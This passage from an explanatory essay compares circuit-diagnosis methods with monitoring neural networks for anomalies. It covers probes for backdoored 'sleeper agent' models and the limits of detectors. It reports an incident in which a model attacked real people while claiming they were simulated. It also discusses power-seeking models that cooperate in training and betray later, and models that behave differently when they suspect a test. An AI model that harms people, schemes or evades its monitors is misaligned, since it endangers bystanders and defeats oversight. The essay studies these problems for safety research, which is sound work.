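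Struss and Dressler's program, GDE+, adds fault models, which here could be that a faulty bulb stays dark and a faulty battery supplies no voltage. Bulb 3 is lit, so it must be working. A working bulb lights only if it has voltage, so the battery works too, which leaves {bulb 1, bulb 2} as the only diagnosis. GDE+ can therefore prove that a part works, whereas GDE can only fail to find evidence that it is faulty.

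Such a proof depends on a complete list of failures. Suppose someone has fitted an emergency bulb, with its own small battery, as bulb 3. If the main battery dies, bulb 3 lights up while the others go dark. The diagnosis that looked absurd is now correct, since bulb 3 does depart from its description, but GDE+ would rule it out and recommend replacing two good bulbs.

### Behavioural modes and the unknown mode

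De Kleer and Williams offered a compromise in their program Sherlock, also from 1989. Each part in Sherlock is in one of several behavioural modes. An inverter, for example, may be working, have its output stuck at 1 or 0, or be in an unknown mode that covers everything else. The unknown mode predicts nothing, so it fits any output. As de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990) explain in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, the rules about this mode convey no information logically. The mode affects the result through its probability, which Sherlock sets very low.

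In the bulb circuit, let each part have its listed failure with a probability of about 1% and an unknown fault with a probability of one in a million. The table compares the three kinds of description, before and after someone measures the battery's voltage and finds that it is zero:

| What the description covers | Both dark bulbs faulty | Battery and lit bulb faulty | Result after a reading of zero volts |
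|---|---|---|---|
| Working parts only | 49% | 49% | Battery and bulb 3 are faulty |
| Working parts and listed failures | 100% | 0% | No diagnosis exists |
| Working parts, listed failures and an unknown mode | Over 99.9% | About 0.01% | Battery is dead and bulb 3 has an unknown fault |

With the unknown mode, the program starts with the sensible explanation but can drop it when the evidence rules it out. Without that mode, the program reaches a contradiction, which shows that the list of failures is incomplete but doesn't identify the part with the unlisted fault.

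Ordinary fault models make the common diagnoses plausible, while an unknown mode keeps the program from ruling out a true fault that nobody has described. Collins (1994) described the same trade-off in a doctoral thesis, noting that earlier methods either depended on explicit fault models or tended to produce unintuitive results. Collins tried to avoid both problems by applying a general theory of physical processes to the broken device. For instance, a leaking pipe still obeys the laws of flow, even if nobody has listed "leak" as a failure. We have no comparable theory of how trained networks can go wrong.

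### Kernel diagnoses and the cost of fault models

Without fault models, adding more parts to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis, so the minimal diagnoses represent all the others. Fault models can break this rule. In the bulb circuit with GDE+, {bulb 1, bulb 2} is a diagnosis, but {bulb 1, bulb 2, bulb 3} is not, because bulb 3 is lit and a lit bulb cannot be faulty.

An ordinary conflict means that at least one of several parts has failed. Fault models can also lead to the conclusion that at least one of several parts works, or to a mixture of the two. De Kleer and colleagues show that the minimal diagnoses represent all diagnoses exactly when every minimal conflict is ordinary.

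The circuit of three multipliers and two adders gives a mixed conflict if "abnormal" means that a part is giving a wrong output at this moment. Adder A2 outputs 12, as it should. If M2's output were wrong, M3 or A2 would also have to be wrong for the sum to be 12. So {M1} is a diagnosis but {M1, M2} is not. This stricter meaning reduces the number of diagnoses from 27 to 18, although the four minimal ones stay the same. A full list reconstructed from those four would include nine impossible combinations.

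De Kleer and colleagues therefore proposed kernel diagnoses. A kernel diagnosis lists some parts as faulty and some as working, and leaves the rest open. Every way of filling in the open parts must give a diagnosis, and removing any part from the list must break this guarantee. The multiplier circuit has six kernel diagnoses. One is "M2 and A2 are faulty", which leaves three parts open and so covers eight diagnoses. Another is "M1 is faulty, and M2, M3 and A2 work", which leaves only A1 open and covers two. Together, the six cover exactly the 18 possible diagnoses.

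Kernel diagnoses are accurate, but there can be exponentially more of them than there are diagnoses, and some may be unnecessary. One example with three parts has six kernel diagnoses, but a suitable choice of three covers every case. Finding the smallest sufficient selection is NP-hard. De Kleer and colleagues point out that chip designers face the same problem when they build a logical function from as few gates as possible, so diagnosis can borrow their approximations.

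Kernel diagnoses also allow each part only two states, working or faulty. If a part can fail in several ways, the number of combinations grows quickly. Five parts with two modes each have 32 combinations, but with four modes each they have 1,024. Nyberg, in *A Generalization of the GDE Minimal Hitting-Set Algorithm to Handle Behavioral Modes*, handles this by giving each part a set of possible modes. Suppose five sensors can each be normal, have a constant bias, have the wrong sensitivity, or have an unknown fault. The statement "sensor 1 has a bias or an unknown fault, and sensor 2 has the wrong sensitivity or an unknown fault" then covers 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 diagnoses. To choose among them, an engineer can rank the modes, with "normal" first and "unknown" last, and keep the diagnoses that no other diagnosis outranks. This requires only a rough order of probability, not exact figures.

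An alternative that needs less computation is to state what can never happen, instead of listing how parts fail. The rule "no bulb lights without voltage" alone would remove the strange diagnosis in the bulb circuit. Friedrich and colleagues studied such rules in *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models*, for descriptions written in Horn clauses, a restricted form of logic. In the worst case, finding one diagnosis takes exponential time with fault models but only polynomial time with impossibility rules. Finding all diagnoses can take exponential time with either method.

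Some impossibility rules also hold for neural networks. In a language model that processes text from left to right, a word cannot influence the activations at earlier words, so no explanation of those activations can depend on it. But this rule follows from the network's layout, which is the same for normal and anomalous mechanisms, so it excludes impossible explanations without showing which of the possible ones involve an anomalous mechanism. A rule may also only seem to state an impossibility, as the emergency bulb shows.

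### Probes as fault models

A probe trained on labelled examples of deception is a fault model because it contains information about what one kind of anomaly looks like. A detector trained only on the trusted set is not a fault model, and it makes different mistakes from the probe.

Take again the layer with two units that average 5 on the trusted set and usually rise and fall together. Suppose that labelled examples of deception have activations near 6 and 4. A simple probe could then use the first activation minus the second as its score, and raise an alarm above 1. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance could raise an alarm above 3:

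| New case | Activations | Probe score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar kind of deception | 6 and 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Unfamiliar kind of deception | 4 and 6 | −2 | 3.2 |
| Harmless but unusual request | 9 and 9 | 0 | 4.2 |

The probe flags the familiar deception but not the unusual request. However, it gives the unfamiliar deception a lower suspicion score than an ordinary request, because the activations moved in the opposite direction. The Mahalanobis detector flags both kinds of deception but also raises a false alarm.

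A fault model does not have to describe a particular trigger or harmful act. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that makes them behave badly when a trigger appears. They trained a probe on the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe detected the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training included neither the trigger nor the behaviour. It relied on the general assumption that a model about to misbehave has activations similar to those of a model answering that it is doing something dangerous.

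That assumption doesn't hold for every anomaly. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe for their "Alice" and "Bob" models, which use a faulty rule when a Bob-like name appears. Because the models were following a bad rule rather than deceiving anyone, they trained the probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. They report that it separated normal from anomalous cases much less well than the original probes did for sleeper agents. One possible reason is that using a faulty rule differs from stating a misconception. The rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the model may represent it just as what this character would say.

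Later tests of classifiers trained on labelled data gave similar results. The classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on attribution graphs of arithmetic errors did little better than chance on errors in word problems. The guard model of Feng and colleagues caught well under half of the bad behaviour of types absent from its training data. Training on known faults therefore helps to detect new ones, but far too little to justify treating the list of known faults as complete.

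When the stakes are low enough for developers to tolerate some failures, they can collect these as labelled examples and use them to improve the detector. Johnston and colleagues compare their offline detectors, which also receive the unlabelled test cases, to this situation. Their online detectors represent the harder problem of catching a failure the first time it happens. Here, nobody can provide an example in advance, and the fifth premise has to hold.

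### Adding an unknown mode to a network monitor

Developers could apply Sherlock's design to a network monitor by training a probe for each known kind of anomaly and using distance from the trusted set as the unknown mode. Feng and colleagues tested a similar system, which combined their guard model with a Mahalanobis distance. The combination caught somewhat more of the unfamiliar failures but still missed over half, and it raised false alarms on harmless text in a language absent from the trusted examples.

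Sherlock can treat every unknown mode as a fault because its description of a circuit covers all the ways each part can work correctly. A trusted set doesn't cover all the ways a network can work correctly, so a monitor that treats every unknown mode as a fault raises false alarms. The monitor therefore needs two unknown modes, one for harmful anomalies and one for harmless novelty.

Neither of these modes makes a definite prediction, which limits what the data can show. Suppose that harmless novelty is a thousand times as common as harmful anomalies of unknown kinds, and that both are equally likely to produce any given activations. By Bayes' rule, the odds after an alarm are still a thousand to one in favor of harmless novelty, however extreme the activations are. The monitor can rule out normal behavior and known kinds of anomaly, but a person or another test has to determine whether the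 case is harmful. Doing better requires some information about how harmful and harmless novelty differ, which is already a weak fault model.

An incident in 2026 illustrates why an unknown mode is still worth having. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

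It is not obvious which probe should detect this failure. A probe for intent to harm might fail if the model treats its victims as simulated, and a probe for deception might fail because the model is not clearly lying to anyone. Developers can now add "dismisses evidence that people are real" to their list of failure modes, but before the incident a detector would probably have needed an unknown mode to cover it.

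### When the flaw is already in the reference

The reference can also be wrong, rather than just incomplete as in the cases so far. De Kleer and colleagues define diagnosis as finding out why "a correctly designed system" does not work as intended. If the design itself is wrong, every part can match its description while the system does the wrong thing. Suppose an engineer installs a heater that is too weak for the room and enters its true power in the model. The room stays cold, as the model predicts, so every residual is zero.

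Matolcsi raises the corresponding problem for mechanistic anomaly detection. A model that wants power might behave well in training because that is the best way to get it, then turn on its users when it finds an opportunity. In one sense its reason has not changed, since it has always done whatever would bring it more power. In that sense the betrayal does not differ from the trusted examples, because the same bad motive was behind all of them.

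ARC's algorithm for leaving out suspicious mechanisms can leave out only those that account for very little of the normal behaviour, so it does not help with a motive like this desire for power, which accounts for all of it.

A defender of anomaly detection can reply that the process has several steps. In training, the model wants power, judges that it would not get away with a betrayal, and therefore cooperates. Later it judges that it would get away with one. A detector that tracked the judgement as well as the motive could register the change. Xu's example of an AI system that waits until day 50 relies on a similar step, the daily check of the date.

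Matolcsi answers that such a narrow definition of "the usual reason" may cause constant false alarms. An honest model's judgements also change in new situations, for instance when it first receives a request that it ought to refuse. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed betrayals in training, in which case the trusted set contains precedents even for the changed judgement. Matolcsi doubts that a trusted set can be varied enough to prevent false alarms and still contain no misbehaviour. Some definition may flag the betrayal without flagging too much else, but he sees no argument that one must exist.

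The objection applies only if the motive is present throughout the trusted set. It does not apply to a backdoor that is inactive on every trusted example, which is another reason why success at detecting backdoors is weak evidence that a method can detect deceptive models.

### Finding the reference elsewhere

Programmers often face design errors. Engineers diagnosing a circuit trust the description and suspect the device, but in model-based software debugging, which Orvalho and colleagues applied to student programs, the description comes from the faulty program and is itself suspect. A test of what the programmer intended reveals the error.

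A program should compute the average of two numbers. Line 1 sets s to a + b, and line 2 sets m to s/3, although it should be s/2. With the inputs 4 and 8, the program outputs 4, but the test requires 6. If both lines were correct, the output would be 4, so {line 1, line 2} is a conflict. If the programmer adds that s should be 12 after line 1, line 2 alone is a conflict, because 12/3 is not 6. The method works without a list of common programming mistakes, but someone has to supply the right values.

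For a deceptive model, the equivalent test would be a situation where people know how an honest model should act and a deceptive one would gain by acting differently. A failure would show that the model had violated its specification, even if the mechanism was the same as in every trusted example. The test gets around the flawed reference by using information from outside it, but it works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

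A few programs change their behaviour when they are being tested. In 2015, US regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. A diagnosis system that included this software in its description of the car would have found every component working as designed. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

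### Models that suspect a test

AI models increasingly recognise when they may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, since a model can suspect one and still act as it would in real use.

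Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring influence. An investigator used interpretability tools to examine each transcript, and a judge scored how far the model's awareness of a test had shaped what it did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached the level at which awareness was connected to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect, so we can't tell whether awareness made the model safer, more reckless or neither.

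A trusted set can cause this problem even if every output in it is good. Suppose the examples come from tests, and in nearly all of them the model behaves well partly because it thinks "this is probably a test". That thought is then part of the normal mechanism. If a deceptive model later stops thinking it and misbehaves, a detector might raise an alarm. But an honest model could trigger the same alarm during ordinary work just by noticing that it isn't being tested. If the detector ignores the difference to avoid false alarms, it loses a possible sign of the deceptive model's misbehaviour.

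Developers could add examples from real use, but they would have to check that the model behaved well in those too. Such checks are getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's account, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. If a monitor overlooks misbehaviour in real use, the example may enter the trusted set and make similar misbehaviour look normal.

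A more direct approach would be to compare a model's mechanisms on similar tasks when it suspects a test and when it does not. Tests are a reasonable source of trusted examples if the mechanisms differ only in the suspicion itself, but not if other steps change too. This comparison needs enough cases without suspicion, which are scarce if the model considers the possibility 96% of the time. Researchers also need a reliable way to identify those cases, and the model's written reasoning may not provide one, since Mythos 5 gave invalid grounds for believing that real people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. No similar rule is available for good behaviour under the same suspicion, and a trusted set consists of good behaviour.
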